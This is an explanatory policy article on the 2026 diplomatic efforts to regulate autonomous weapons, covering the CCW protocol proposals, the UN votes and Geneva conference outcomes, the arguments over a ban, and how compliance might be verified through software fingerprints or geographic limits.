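The main treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols already restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. A proposed new protocol would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. Human Rights Watch (2026) praised a draft with this structure at an expert meeting on 1 September and urged states to adopt it or something stronger.

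The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict or control, and those that target people directly. Under the second ban, a missile defence system could still be legal, but a sentry gun that shoots at anyone who approaches could not. For other autonomous weapons, states could limit the kinds of target and where and how long the weapons may operate.

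Governments need to define "predictable" carefully, because a treaty that required weapons to be fully predictable would ban every weapon with learned vision. But people may be able to predict a weapon's effects well enough if they restrict its use.

Suppose a drone wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles and attacks whatever it flags. If commanders send it over a road for 20 minutes and six civilian vehicles pass, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6 per cent. If it stays for ten hours and 180 pass, the chance is 84 per cent. Neither figure would be acceptable near a village, but limits on time and place can reduce some of the risk that testers can't, even though the recogniser remains just as opaque.

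The proposal therefore addresses the critics' complaint about tests fairly directly, by making a state's ability to predict harm a condition of using the weapon. States would still need a threshold, and the phrase "adequately predict" is vague enough that they could disagree widely about where to set it.

### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

On 29 October 2026, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution urging states to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos* gives these positions before the Geneva conference:

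| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Voted against, and proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text |
| Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus | Voted against |
| China | Abstained, and says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe |
| Iran, Saudi Arabia | Abstained |
| Brazil | Called for binding rules on behalf of 47 states |
| France | Joined 50 states in calling human control over force urgent |

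The vote shows wide support, but it doesn't bind anyone. Several countries that are among the most important makers of military drones voted no or abstained. A French researcher, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, calls China's ambiguity calculated. China can appear to support a treaty without having to accept one yet.

The convention's review conference ran in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other states had proposed opening negotiations on rules. Ukraine depends heavily on drones, but it was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

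The convention works by consensus, so any member can stop an agreement. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The states eventually agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

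Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. The experts had already agreed on possible elements of a text and now have a mandate to turn them into an instrument, but the same states can still insist that it be voluntary or block it.

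A majority of states could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where no single state would have a veto. Such a treaty could be stronger and might be finished sooner, but the United States and Russia would probably stay out of it.

A researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues in Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that policymakers have more options than a binding treaty or nothing. Policymakers can also vary what the rules cover and how restrictive they are.

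### The arguments over a ban

Supporters of a ban want states to act before the weapons become common. The ICRC cites the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before armies used such lasers widely. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) claims that armies are already deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. Just Security describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. The claim that it is autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, so outsiders can't be sure how it works, but states may be running out of time to act before such weapons become common.

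The comparison with lasers is only partly encouraging, because armies had other ways to disable enemy soldiers and gave up little by renouncing lasers that blind. Autonomy lets a drone keep attacking after jamming cuts its radio link, which is valuable in the kind of war that armies now expect. Anti-personnel landmines are a closer comparison because armies found them useful. Most states have banned them, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty.

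Supporters also worry about who will get the weapons. The UN human rights office has warned that criminals and armed groups could obtain weapons that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A treaty wouldn't bind criminal gangs, but it could stop companies in member states from making and selling these weapons. It would do less to stop people from modifying ordinary drones with free software.

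Even if a treaty banned no weapons, it could specify how much evidence a commander needs about a weapon that uses machine learning before trusting it. Opponents can correctly reply that the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, whatever weapon an army uses, but those laws don't set a standard of evidence.

Opponents of a ban also argue that it would lead to more civilian deaths if autonomous weapons eventually hit fewer civilians than frightened or exhausted soldiers do. This resembles the argument about delaying self-driving cars. It is possible, and it is a reason to let states revise a treaty as evidence improves, but nobody yet has injury data for autonomous weapons comparable to Waymo's data for its cars. The ICRC observes that today's most technologically advanced wars have still caused widespread devastation. This is a reason to doubt that better technology protects civilians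 by itself, although it doesn't show that autonomous weapons are inaccurate, because commanders also choose how much harm to accept.

The most serious objection to a ban is that careful states might obey it while others cheated. Its strength depends on whether cheating could be detected.

### Checking compliance in software

Inspectors can't tell by looking at a drone whether it needs a person's permission to fire. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, according to Just Security, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. A user might be able to remove that step by changing the software, so an inspector who approved the drone would know little about what it could do later.

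It can be hard to tell from battlefield evidence whether a weapon acted autonomously. A 2021 UN report described the possible autonomous use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating forces in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drone had operated fully autonomously, but its maker disputes this. A strike could look the same from the ground whether or not a distant operator had approved it.

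GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, says the spread of autonomous weapons is impossible to monitor because they are developed from civilian AI. It also claims that learning systems change unpredictably during deployment, which makes earlier legal reviews meaningless. The second claim goes too far, because an army can freeze a network's software before using it, and an inspector could check the frozen version.

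A state could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each approved version of a weapon's software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal how the weapon works. After a suspicious attack, inspectors could compare it with the software in a recovered drone. They could also ask for the drone's targeting records, if the state had to keep them. Comparing fingerprints would expose some unapproved changes, but it wouldn't help if the drone blew up, and a match would show only which version was on board. A state could also cheat by keeping a second set of drones hidden from inspectors.

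A ban can still have some effect without reliable inspections. Member states would stop openly buying the forbidden weapons and training soldiers to use them, and an engineer who learned of a secret programme could cite a clear rule against it. These pressures work best on states with a free press and independent courts, so cheating remains a concern.

Even a narrow rule can meet resistance. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution. The Senate committee's draft would nevertheless forbid the Pentagon to use AI for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon, so Congress may impose a limit much like the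 one American diplomats opposed at the United Nations.

Rules about where weapons may go are easier to check than rules about their software. For example, two rivals could agree to keep armed drones at least 20 kilometres from a disputed border. The rule would have to cover every armed drone, since radar can't distinguish an autonomous one from a piloted one, but each side could watch for violations without the other having to reveal how its weapons choose their targets. The rule would make it less likely that two machines start a war, though it wouldn't protect a village in a war already under way.
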